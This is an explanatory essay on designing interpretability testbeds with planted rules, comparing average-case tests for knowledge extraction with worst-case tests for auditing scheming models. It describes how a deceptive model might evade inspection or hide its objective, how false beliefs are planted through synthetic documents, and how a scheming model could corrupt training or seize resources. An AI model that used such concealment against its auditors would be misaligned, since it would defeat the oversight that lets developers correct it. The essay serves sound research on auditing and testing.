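# Choosing how hard to hide planted rules in interpretability tests: average-case and worst-case standards

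## Planted rules and the two purposes they serve

Interpretability is the study of which features of an input a trained neural network responds to and how it turns them into an output. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the computation it produces, and in most cases nobody understands that computation. Researchers have proposed many methods for understanding it. To test which methods work, they often deliberately train a rule into a model and ask people who do not know the rule to recover it. The result depends on how hard the rule is to find, and the right difficulty depends on what the method is for.

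### A rule with a known answer

Suppose a language model is trained to give advice on buying cars. Each prompt describes one car by its brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price, and the model answers yes or no. Its makers trained it to say yes to a used car if the price is below $50,000, and to a new car if the engine has more than 350 horsepower. Only the car's condition (used or new), price and horsepower then affect the answer. This rule is invented, but Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 models on rules of the same general kind, a third of them about cars.

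An investigator who sees only a handful of a model's answers will struggle to identify its planted rule. If the rule depends on three out of ten facts about a car, there are 120 ways to choose those facts. Three yes-or-no conditions sort cars into eight kinds, and 58 possible rules give a yes for exactly four of those kinds and depend on all three conditions. That gives almost 7,000 candidate rules, even if the investigator already knows the cut-offs for price and horsepower. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of them. With unlimited questions, the investigator would eventually find the rule, at least if it is this simple. When questions are limited or the rule affects answers only in rare situations, looking inside the model should help, and interpretability methods are meant to make that possible.

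This is hard to establish on an ordinary model. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking the hypotheses. The last step is difficult when nobody knows the true answer. An explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong, because networks often solve problems in ways that would not have occurred to a person. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. They also describe a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) using Fourier transforms. An investigator could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the network carries digits, as a person would.

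A planted rule removes this problem. It is a rule, fact, preference or objective that a test's makers deliberately trained into a model, so they know the right answer and can check the investigator's answer against it. Researchers call a language model with a deliberately trained behaviour a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology labs. A testbed is a set of models with planted rules, together with the procedure for investigating them and scoring the answers.

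Zhong and colleagues train the rule into the model, although writing it into the prompt would be easier, because a method could find a prompted rule just by reading the prompt. That would show nothing about its power to recover something the model has learned. Training also makes the behaviour stable. The model's makers know what it does, because they chose the rule and can measure how closely the model follows it, but they do not know how its internals carry the rule out. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that a model trained on a decision tree contains anything shaped like a tree.

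A further assumption, which matters more for test design, is that model organisms are representative of the models developers deploy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that people who evaluate methods on model organisms make this assumption implicitly. If it is wrong, a method may do well on the testbed and badly everywhere else, or the reverse. But different users apply methods to different models, and two uses in particular call for different test designs.

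### Learning science from a model

The first use is knowledge extraction, which means reading out something a trained model has learned about the world. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if a network outperforms every tool people have designed for a scientific task, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. A network that predicts protein structure may represent regularities in folding that no biologist has written down, and one that reads medical scans better than a radiologist may represent regularities in disease.

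An older proposal, microscope AI, would make this the main way of using advanced AI. It comes from Chris Olah, who then led the Clarity team at OpenAI. Its best-known statement is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Hubinger presents as an interpretation of Olah's thinking. Olah worried that people concerned with AI safety had accepted building agents, systems that act in the world, despite the dangers. The alternative was to train a model only to predict, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and let people act on the findings. Olah's example was Google Translate. Most users want translations from it, but a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge the system picked up in learning to translate. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and placed more hope in other uses of interpretability, but the idea is scientifically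 interesting whether or not they can compete.

A model can be very hard to read even when nobody is hiding anything. Training rewards a predictive model for accurate predictions, whether or not it stores regularities in a form that people can follow. As a result, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Some of the concepts that a network uses may also have no human name, a problem Olah expected to get worse once models passed human level. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that obstacles such as superposition (a network's use of overlapping patterns to represent more features than it has neurons) would hinder confident conclusions even if models could not deliberately obscure their thoughts. Realistic concealment is this kind of difficulty, which comes from the way ordinary training stores information.

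### Auditing a model that may be scheming

The second use is the alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not intend. Much of what an audit looks for is no better hidden than a scientific regularity. For example, a model may have learned to flatter its users because flattery earned high ratings, but it does nothing to hide this from the auditor. Olah had such cases in mind when describing interpretability as a second chance, in which developers inspect the model before release, discover that it has learned the wrong thing, and train it again. In Hubinger's account, this works only if the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

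A scheming model breaks the condition because it pretends to be aligned and hides its aims so that it can pursue them later. To do this, it needs some understanding of how its developers train and test it, which may extend to their interpretability tools. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model that expects an inspection might evade it simply by adopting a policy of not thinking about deception very often. Developers can also accidentally make deception harder to detect. If they find signs of deception and change the training until the signs disappear, they cannot tell whether they have removed the deception or only made it undetectable.

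An auditor does not know beforehand whether a model will work against the audit. To test audits against models that do, the makers of a testbed have to build in that resistance. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuditBench* that a model that readily confesses its planted behaviour when an auditor asks is an unrealistic stand-in for more capable models that might hide their misalignment competently. Adversarial concealment is difficulty that the makers add on purpose, by training or instructing the model to keep others from finding the rule.

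### Two standards for judging a method

Suppose a routine for searching a house covers nineteen of the twenty places where keys usually turn up. That is excellent for someone who keeps mislaying their keys, because the keys end up in the twentieth place only now and then. It means much less to a police officer looking for keys that the occupant has hidden, because an occupant who knows the routine will put them in the twentieth place every time.

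The owner of the lost keys is applying an average-case standard, which judges a method by its expected success over cases like those it will meet in use. In interpretability the cases are models, and this standard suits knowledge extraction because training does not store regularities in places chosen to help or hinder a search. The officer needs a worst-case standard, which judges a method by its success on the hardest case that a stated adversary could produce. An occupant who could set the keys in the concrete foundations would defeat any search short of demolition, so a worst-case claim has little content until it specifies what the hider knows and can do.

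Each standard can mislead when applied to the other purpose. A scientist who rejected every method that a determined adversary could fool might discard one that works well on models nobody has tampered with. An auditor who relied on a method's high average performance would be assuming that the model under inspection resembles the models used to compute that average, but a scheming model might not resemble them.

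The older literature uses "best-case" and "worst-case" in another sense. In Hubinger's writing, they describe how much of a model an investigator has to understand. Best-case transparency means picking some part of the model and explaining it. Worst-case transparency means being able to say whether a given property exists anywhere in the model. Hubinger treats models produced by ordinary training separately from deceptive models that may evade the tools, so a "worst-case" question in this sense can arise even about a model that is not deceptive.

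### How a rule gets into a language model

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller, more specific dataset. Test makers often leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, that modifies their effect. Most planted rules in language models are added through fine-tuning, and the data are usually of two types.

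The first type is example conversations, which demonstrate the behaviour. For the car rule, these would be descriptions of cars, each followed by the answer the rule requires. Zhong and colleagues used 100,000 such examples for each of their models. Looser behaviours need real dialogue. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed another language model to play an assistant with the desired behaviour and collected 3,000 conversations that displayed it. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the target model would act normally the rest of the time. Training counted only the assistant's side of each exchange.

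Synthetic documents, the second type, describe the behaviour or fact without demonstrating it. The makers have a language model write texts that treat the desired claim as true, then train the target on them as if "they were additional pre-training data" (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant several falsehoods, including the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that world might contain (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and revised them after a round of criticism. The researchers put a marker at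 the head of each document and mixed 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts, so that the model would not bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the model on the mixture.

The same technique can plant a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an assistant called PRISM-4, in which the evaluators had observed the behaviour. When the researchers then told the model that it was PRISM-4, it showed that behaviour. A document version of the car rule might be a set of invented reviews of a car-buying assistant that favours cheap used cars and powerful new ones. The model would never see any of the assistant's actual advice.

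### The tools that investigators use

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its internals, especially its activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way from prompt to answer. Of the six tools that come up repeatedly in tests with planted rules, only prefilling is a black-box method.

- Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply, for instance "yes, because", and letting the model continue from there.
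- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a meaning a person can name.
- The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next words, to the activations of an earlier layer, and so shows which words the computation favours at that point.
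- An activation oracle, in the form that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed, is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers plain-language questions about them.
- Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model is writing, often the difference between its activations on honest and on dishonest text, to see how the reply changes.
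- Gradient attribution calculates how strongly a small change in each part of the input would shift the output, so that in the car example the price should score high and the colour low.

### Where auditing games came from

A test with a planted rule becomes a game when one party hides the rule and another has to find it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has run such a game, says the format is adapted from a common practice in cybersecurity. In interpretability, it goes back at least to Olah's team at OpenAI. One researcher would modify an image network, perhaps so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

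Hubinger adapted the game to language models in *Automating Auditing* (2021), with three human roles. A judge specifies how the model should behave. An attacker alters a model to produce the worst violation of the specification that seems likely to go unnoticed. An auditor examines the altered model's internals, without access to the original model or the attacker's data, and describes what is wrong. The judge then scores the description. In one example, the attacker fine-tunes the model on false facts about capital cities. Hubinger was unsure whether the auditor should be allowed to run the model on inputs of their choice, but leaned towards allowing it. If ordinary testing exposes the change, the exercise hasn't shown that interpretability tools are useful, and the attacker needs to find a change that testing would miss.

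In June 2022 Hubinger's tech tree recommended auditing games as a way to make progress on questions about a whole model, and by that November a version with a red team and a blue team was circulating. The blue team first states what its method can do, for example detect whether a model is searching for the best option. The red team builds models to test that claim. A judge checks that the blue team succeeds by using its method and not by exploiting an accident of the set-up. After each success the red team devises a harder test. The proposal acknowledged that to build a model that certainly does, or certainly does not, contain some internal process, the red team would already need the detector that the game is meant to test. Planting a rule about behaviour largely avoids this problem, because the red team can confirm the behaviour from outside.

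The opponent in all of these games is a person or a team. If the red team uses ordinary fine-tuning to train an obscure rule into the model, the rule may be hard to find, but the model has not been trained to hide it. When Anthropic ran a blind game on a language model in 2025, the researchers who built the model noticed that it readily revealed the objective they had given it, so they trained it further never to do so.

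## Deciding what kind of hiding the test needs

Training a model never to admit its objective makes sense in a test of auditing methods. In a test of knowledge extraction, the same extra training would mark methods down for failing at something their users don't need. A designer can usually work out what kind of hiding a test needs by asking four questions, in this order:

1. Does anything gain from the rule staying hidden?
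2. If so, could it know how investigators will search?
3. What does it cost to miss a rule, and what does it cost to report one that isn't there?
4. Can anyone check the answer independently afterwards?

The first questions are whether anyone gains from hiding the rule and what they know about the method. The answers determine whether the test needs an average-case or worst-case standard. They also determine its concealment level, which is a step on a stated scale from no hiding to method-aware hiding. The harm an error would do and whether findings can be checked then determine how high a method must score before anyone should rely on it. Designers who start with the harm can easily mistake a serious error for evidence of an adversary.

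### Who or what would be hiding the rule

A scheming model benefits from hiding its aims, because developers who discovered them would retrain it. People can benefit from concealment too. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, imagines a terrorist who joins the team labelling a model's training data in order to poison it. A commenter replied that more ordinary causes have already corrupted data in important software projects, including disgruntled employees, criminal groups, internet trolls, software bugs and an intern's mistake. The deliberate and accidental causes are different cases for a test designer, because an employee who plants a secret trigger will try to hide it, while nobody chooses a bug's location to avoid detection.

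Sometimes the training process favours hidden rules without anyone intending it. Another commenter pointed out that the rarity of a dangerous kind of model offers little protection if people keep training new models until one turns up. A developer who retrains after every failed audit and stops at the first clean one is doing something similar, and may select for problems that the audit cannot detect, even if none of the models has any information about audits. Such a developer should answer yes to the first question.

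If a laboratory trains a network once to predict protein structures and then inspects it, the test does not need worst-case hiding, because the training does not depend on whether a biologist can read the result.

### The two standards as formulas

Write s(m, M) for the score, between 0 and 1, that method m earns on model M. If users will meet model M with probability p(M), the average-case standard ranks methods by their expected score:

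A(m) = Σ p(M) · s(m, M), summed over all models M.

The choice of p matters as much as the choice of method, and a testbed can only approximate the right one.

For the worst-case standard, let C be the set of concealments that the test permits, and let s(m, c) be the method's score when the red team has hidden the rule by concealment c. Then

W(m) = min s(m, c), taken over all c in C.

A method that is good enough in the worst case is also good enough on average, provided that C covers the cases in the average, because a minimum can't exceed an average over the same set. But a method can be good enough on average and still fail in the worst case. Commenters on Shlegeris's post added that the worst case is often easier to optimise for, because only one case matters, but much harder to do acceptably well in. If C includes every conceivable concealment, W(m) is zero for every method, so it can't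 be used to rank them.

One commenter expected most worst-case assumptions to make a problem entirely impossible, but saw no objection to assuming the worst about one aspect of it. A testbed can do this by averaging over rules r and taking the minimum only over ways of hiding them:

Σ p(r) · min s(m, r, c), with the minimum over c in C.

This suits cases where an adversary controls how a model hides its rule but not which rule it learned. The discussion also produced a standard between the average and the minimum, namely the score a method reaches on all but a small share of cases, perhaps one in a hundred. Engineers already measure website response times this way.

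### Why the order of moves matters

In the method-aware case, the hider sees method m and then picks c*(m), the concealment on which m scores lowest, so the score s(m, c*(m)) is W(m). A hider who cannot see the method has to guess it. If the hider guesses another method g and picks c*(g), the score is s(m, c*(g)), which is never below W(m) and may be far above it. A good score against an uninformed hider therefore doesn't show that m's worst-case score is good.

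An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are two ways to hide a rule: the model denies it when asked, or its internals spread the rule thinly across many features. The investigator can use prefilling or a sparse autoencoder, and each recovers the following share of rules:

| | Model denies the rule | Rule spread across many features |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 20% | 80% |
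| Sparse autoencoder | 70% | 30% |

If nobody is hiding the rule and ordinary training spreads it in nine models out of ten, prefilling recovers 74% on average and the autoencoder recovers 34%, so prefilling is the better tool for these models.

If the hider sees the investigator's choice before choosing a concealment, prefilling's recovery rate falls to 20% and the autoencoder's to 30%, so the investigator should switch to the autoencoder and expect 30%. If the hider has to commit first and the investigator learns which concealment was used, the hider's best choice is denial, and the investigator responds with the autoencoder and recovers 70%. The methods and concealments are the same in both cases, so the investigator gains the extra 40 percentage points by moving second.

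When neither side sees the other's move, the investigator can choose at random, using prefilling 40% of the time and the autoencoder 60%. This recovers half the rules whichever concealment the hider picks, even if the hider knows the odds. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Gurkenglas proposed a similar defence for microscope AI, which is to read the model from a randomly chosen perspective so that an attack cannot target that perspective.

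Using both tools every time would be better still, if the investigator could tell which answer was right when the two conflicted. The hider might then combine denial with spreading, which could reduce both tools to their lower scores. The result would depend on whether C allows that combination, so the makers of a testbed should list the permitted concealments before anyone computes a minimum.

In real audits, either the tool or the trained model can come first. If researchers publish a tool and a developer then trains a model on text that includes the paper, the model may have learned about the tool, and a scheming model could use that knowledge. If researchers invent the tool after training has ended, nobody could have adapted the weights to it, although the model might still change its behaviour during the inspection if it works out what is happening. Public testbeds favour investigators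 by default, because the red team hides its rules and releases the models, and people who build methods can then spend years adjusting them to those particular concealments. In the example, they would approach 70%, whereas a hider who moved last would hold them to 30%. To measure the method-aware case, a red team has to build new models after the method is fixed.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

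Shlegeris wrote the post to separate the different reasons people often have for wanting to assume the worst. The reason that most clearly justifies adversarial concealment is that something is optimising against you. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will probably find a trick that they miss. It doesn't help that harmful actions are only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because the AI is searching for them. An auditor facing a scheming model is in the same situation, and removing most of the model's hiding places achieves little if it can use the rest.

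A different reason is that most of the options may be bad even though nobody is choosing the bad ones on purpose. Shlegeris's example is an argument that training has more ways to arrive at a deceptive model than at a reliably aligned one. Training does not deliberately select for deceptive models, so if half of the models it could find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half. The concern therefore depends on how common the bad cases are. For an auditor, this affects how likely a model is to be scheming at all. It might mean, for a scientist, that ordinary training stores most regularities in an unreadable form, which the expected score A(m) already captures.

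Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper on every message, although most messages have none, because a scheme that is secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Researchers on knowledge extraction could practise on deliberately hidden rules for the same reason. This works only if the hidden rules are harder versions of the natural ones, which isn't guaranteed. In the table above, the autoencoder performs well against denial, which a red team might train in on purpose, but badly against spreading, which can occur without one.

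Shlegeris also argues that if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, extra work helps most near the middle, where success and failure are about equally likely. Someone who is optimistic overall should then work on cases that are worse than they expect, and a pessimist on cases that are better. One commenter objected that the best target also depends on how many others are working on it and how tractable it is. Aiming for the middle also helps with setting the difficulty of a test for either purpose, since researchers can't tell good methods from bad ones if every method scores close to zero or close to 100%.

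Some plans need many things to go right. A commenter recalled a mortgage startup whose app relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and each service works exactly 95% of the time, all twelve work at once only 54% of the time. Knowledge extraction has this problem because each step in reverse engineering a network can go wrong. The remedy is to make each step more reliable, and imagining an opponent would not help with that. The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. That is a good reason for test designers to doubt their own forecasts, whatever they are testing.

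A later review complained that the post lists these arguments without explaining the deep differences between them. Mary Phuong's suggestion in the post addresses much of this complaint. Phuong distinguishes between when to believe that things will go badly and when to focus on the cases where they do. An auditor of a model that may be scheming has reason to believe that things will go badly. A scientist who adopts adversarial concealment for the sake of generality is only choosing to focus on the bad cases, so a low score on that test isn't a prediction that the method will fail on ordinary models.

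### What errors cost

If a share π of the models that investigators examine contain a rule worth finding, the expected cost per model is

π × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × (false-find rate) × (cost of a false find).

Suppose investigators examine 1,000 models, ten of which contain such a rule. Their method misses 20% of the rules and reports a rule in 10% of the models that have none, which gives two misses and 99 false finds. If each false find wastes a week of someone's time and each miss sets a research programme back ten weeks, the misses waste 20 weeks and the false finds waste 99, so the scientists should look for a more cautious method. If each miss instead lets a dangerous model into use, and that is as bad as losing 1,000 weeks, the two misses are as bad as losing 2,000 weeks. The auditors should then accept many more false finds to avoid even one miss. When the models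 may be scheming, the formula must also use the worst-case miss rate, which may be much higher than 20%.

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano describes more exactly when average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Suppose a system makes T decisions, each decision changes the total value by at most ρ, and developers need k decisions' worth of time to retrain the system on what has just happened. The goal is for the total value to fall short of what an aligned system would have achieved by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With ρ, k and the constant all set to 1, the permitted loss is 100 over 10,000 decisions (0.01 each) and 1,000 over a million (0.001 each). But the guarantee is only meaningful if ρk, the damage the system can do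 before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Most knowledge extraction fits this description. A lab that tests a wrong rule about protein folding loses some time, drops the rule and tries another. An audit for flattery may fit too, because users complain and developers can retrain. An audit for scheming doesn't fit, because Christiano's conditions require that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt training or seize control of resources, and a scheming model might do either. Christiano also doesn't regard low stakes as safe in themselves, because even if every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny pieces, things could still get worse piece by piece if people could not understand what the AI was doing.

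Mistakes can also do serious harm where deliberate concealment is unlikely. Doctors might use a rule extracted from a network that reads medical scans, and a mistake could kill a patient. But there is no reason to expect the network to mislead them, so training test networks to conceal their rules would test for a danger the doctors don't face. They need to know how often the method fails on networks like theirs, including unusual ones, so the score it reaches on 99% of those networks would be more informative than the mean or an adversarial minimum.

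### Checking a find and checking a clean result

A scientist who extracts a rule from a network can test the rule by experiment. If it predicts how a new protein will fold, a laboratory can make the protein and check. The experiment doesn't show whether the interpretability method read the network correctly. A prediction might fail because the method misread the network or because the network itself was wrong, and it might succeed even if the scientist imagined the rule rather than found it in the network. This hardly matters to a biologist who ends up with a true rule about folding.

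In some subjects, researchers can check their findings against proven theory. Daniel Filan, reviewing *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, suggested testing microscope AI on Go. Players had learned a lot from the moves of superhuman programs, but Filan knew of no new knowledge that had come from looking inside them. Mathematicians have satisfactorily worked out only the late endgame, so researchers could compare what they found in a program with that theory. Filan didn't know of anyone who had established even whether the programs had learned it. In chess, researchers later extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried teaching them to grandmasters.

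It is easier for an auditor to check a specific suspicion than to confirm that a model has no hidden objective. If the auditor suspects that a model gives worse medical advice to users who mention a rival company, a few hundred conversations should confirm or refute it. To rule out any hidden objective, the auditor would have to know how the model behaves in situations nobody has tried, including ones in which it believes nobody is watching. More behavioural testing doesn't solve this problem. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that relying on evaluations of alignment means trusting that models can't game them. Months of good behaviour after release aren't proof either, because a scheming model would behave well until it had a reason not to.

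When a scientific search finds nothing, that result is equally hard to confirm, because the method may have missed some of the knowledge in the network. But people rarely base decisions on the claim that a network contains no further knowledge, whereas they do release models because an audit found no problems.

Planted rules matter more to auditors than to people extracting science from models, because on a real model a missed objective looks the same as a correct all-clear. A method for extracting science can build up a record as its rules are confirmed in the laboratory, and a testbed mostly speeds this up. Auditors can't build up a record of their misses this way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the hidden objective in the blind game at Anthropic, and the fourth team's result can be counted as a miss only because the organisers had planted the objective.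 Auditors therefore have to estimate their miss rate from planted rules, and that rate affects how far a clean audit should reduce suspicion. If the planted rules are easier to find than real hidden objectives would be, auditors will underestimate their miss rate, and nothing later in the process is likely to reveal the error before it does harm.

### When the knowledge source is not trusted

Microscope AI is hard to classify as either science or auditing. Its purpose is scientific, which suggests the average-case standard, but part of its appeal is that people needn't trust the model enough to let it act. People who don't trust it to act might also wonder whether it could misstate or withhold what it has learned.

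*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how people might use predictive models safely, warns that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because its behaviour outside the training data could be arbitrary. It could, for example, be a deceptive agent pretending to be a predictor. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Gurkenglas contrasted an oracle, which answers questions, with a microscope, a model people learn from by reading its internals. Gurkenglas argued that people must give an oracle an incentive to be useful, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Ofer replied that a microscope also has to come from some training process, which rewards it for correct answers to questions such as which word comes next. Steven Byrnes, who was optimistic about the general approach, half-jokingly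 described training a model under encryption in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and only then digging it up to inspect it. Even then, Byrnes thought, an ambitious misaligned system could have left traps on the hard drive for its readers.

The usual reply is that a pure predictor has no motive to hide anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which generates hypotheses about the world and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It is designed to have no persistent goals and no awareness of its own situation, and it can only compute probabilities. Such a system would have no reason to hide a regularity from a biologist and would not know that the biologist existed.

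This reply relies on two claims, that the system doesn't know its situation and that it doesn't care what happens. The first is easily true of a network that has seen only protein structures. But a language model trained on the internet has read about AI developers and probably about interpretability. Gurkenglas suggested telling the model almost nothing about our world, so it couldn't tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes answered that this might be safer but would make the model dramatically less useful, since it wouldn't understand, for example, what causes Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes added that the model might still learn quite a lot from observing its own algorithm.

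A newer version of the argument relies only on the second claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers, but requires that training never reward it for those effects. Byrnes had wanted a microscope that did not model them at all. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody may choose between versions by looking at what happened after release. The dataset also separates facts from claims. Most text enters it as "this person wrote X", and the system separately assigns a probability to X being true. This is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it explains.

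Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training could raise the share within a band. For illustration, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training could make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and few predictors would produce such a pattern by accident. C_bad should be small because training contains no signal that favours the pattern.

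The argument concerns how rare dangerous models are, and Shlegeris accepts arguments of that kind about training because the training algorithm does not search for dangerous models. The argument is also conditional. Bengio and colleagues specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it, and they describe reading out all of a model's knowledge as only partly solved. Knowledge that the system cannot express in words might never appear in its explanations. They also consider whether an optimiser with its own aims could form inside the network, and answer that it would either show up in the explanations or have to maintain the rare, coordinated pattern of errors. The bound applies to one training run, so a developer who discards predictors until one gives welcome answers reintroduces the selection that the design is meant to exclude.

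A predictor can also mislead without any motive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, a perfect predictor of the camera's output will keep predicting a diamond. Similarly, a model that predicts text may reproduce a popular mistake even though its internals represent the truth. The microscope has an advantage over asking the model here, because it is meant to read what the model represents about the vault rather than the predicted picture. These failures come from ordinary training, so a test of knowledge extraction should include them as realistic concealment.

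Experiments offer some protection even against a model that does have a motive, since a false rule tends to fail in the laboratory. They protect less well against a rule that holds in every cheap experiment but fails in an expensive one. They don't protect against omissions at all, since no experiment would reveal that a model had withheld its best idea for a drug.

Microscope AI therefore needs an audit before the science starts, and the full procedure includes one. During training, people use interpretability tools to verify that the model isn't pursuing goals. The model may be adversarial, so this verification calls for the worst-case standard and adversarial concealment. If the model passes, the average-case standard suits the rest of the work. The verification is hard even in principle. To predict what a skilled planner would do next, a model must do something like planning, and a tool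 would have to distinguish this from planning on the model's own behalf.

A designer can reasonably skip the adversarial part of the test for a network trained only on protein structures. Skipping it is much harder to justify for a general assistant further trained with rewards for getting results, because that training gives the assistant the stake in outcomes that Bengio and colleagues want to exclude. A team that hopes to learn chemistry from such an assistant should also test its extraction methods on models trained to withhold information.

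## Planting a rule in a network trained from scratch

The most direct way to hide a planted rule realistically is to have a network learn it through ordinary training. The red team chooses a rule, generates data that obey it, and trains a new network on those data alone. The blue team then tries to recover the rule from the network. The red team doesn't specify how the network stores the rule, so the difficulty of finding it comes from ordinary training. However, the network may not learn the rule at all, even if its predictions are almost perfect.

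### What a real extraction looks like

The blue team's task should resemble a real extraction, and the chess program AlphaZero is an unusually complete example. DeepMind built AlphaZero to learn chess by playing against itself, without human games. It plays better than any person, and Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for chess knowledge that no human player has (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

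AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses it to explore continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in one layer's activations, and that a position shows more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. They focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61% of the points, so these positions probably involved something AlphaZero learned late.

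For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. Let z⁺(t) be the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) the activations at the same point in rejected line j. They looked for the vector v whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for all t and j.

Keeping the total small pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. However, v = 0 also satisfies the condition, so a working version needs some way to exclude it. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

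The method worked on concepts that people had already labelled. In one layer, the inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, and for 76% when the concepts came from the chess engine Stockfish. Strengthening a concept's vector also improved AlphaZero's moves on puzzles about that concept, so the network seems to use these vectors.

The next test, which removed 97.6% of the new, unlabelled candidates, was whether another player could learn from them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the others, and checked that it improved more than it did after training on random AlphaZero positions.

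To check for novelty, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and calculated the main directions in which the activations varied within each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the directions from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

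Finally, four grandmasters tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
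| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study included a comparison with random positions for the student network but not for the grandmasters, so some of their gain could have come from studying any AlphaZero analysis. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

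One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle illustrating this concept, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, planning to then retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it immediately. The detour weakened the defences around the black king. The network has no label for this idea, and the researchers could describe it only by studying examples and comparing its vector with those of familiar concepts.

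They also can't say how many concepts they missed. Their method would overlook any concept that the network does not store as a direction, and the filters may have discarded some good concepts. Estimating a miss rate requires knowing in advance what the network should contain.

### Planting motifs in simulated DNA

Genomics researchers often know the rules because they write them themselves. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short patterns in DNA, known as motifs. Biologists train networks to predict from a DNA sequence whether a protein will bind to it, and then try to recover the motifs from the network. To test how well they can recover the motifs, they can train the network on artificial DNA that contains motifs they chose.

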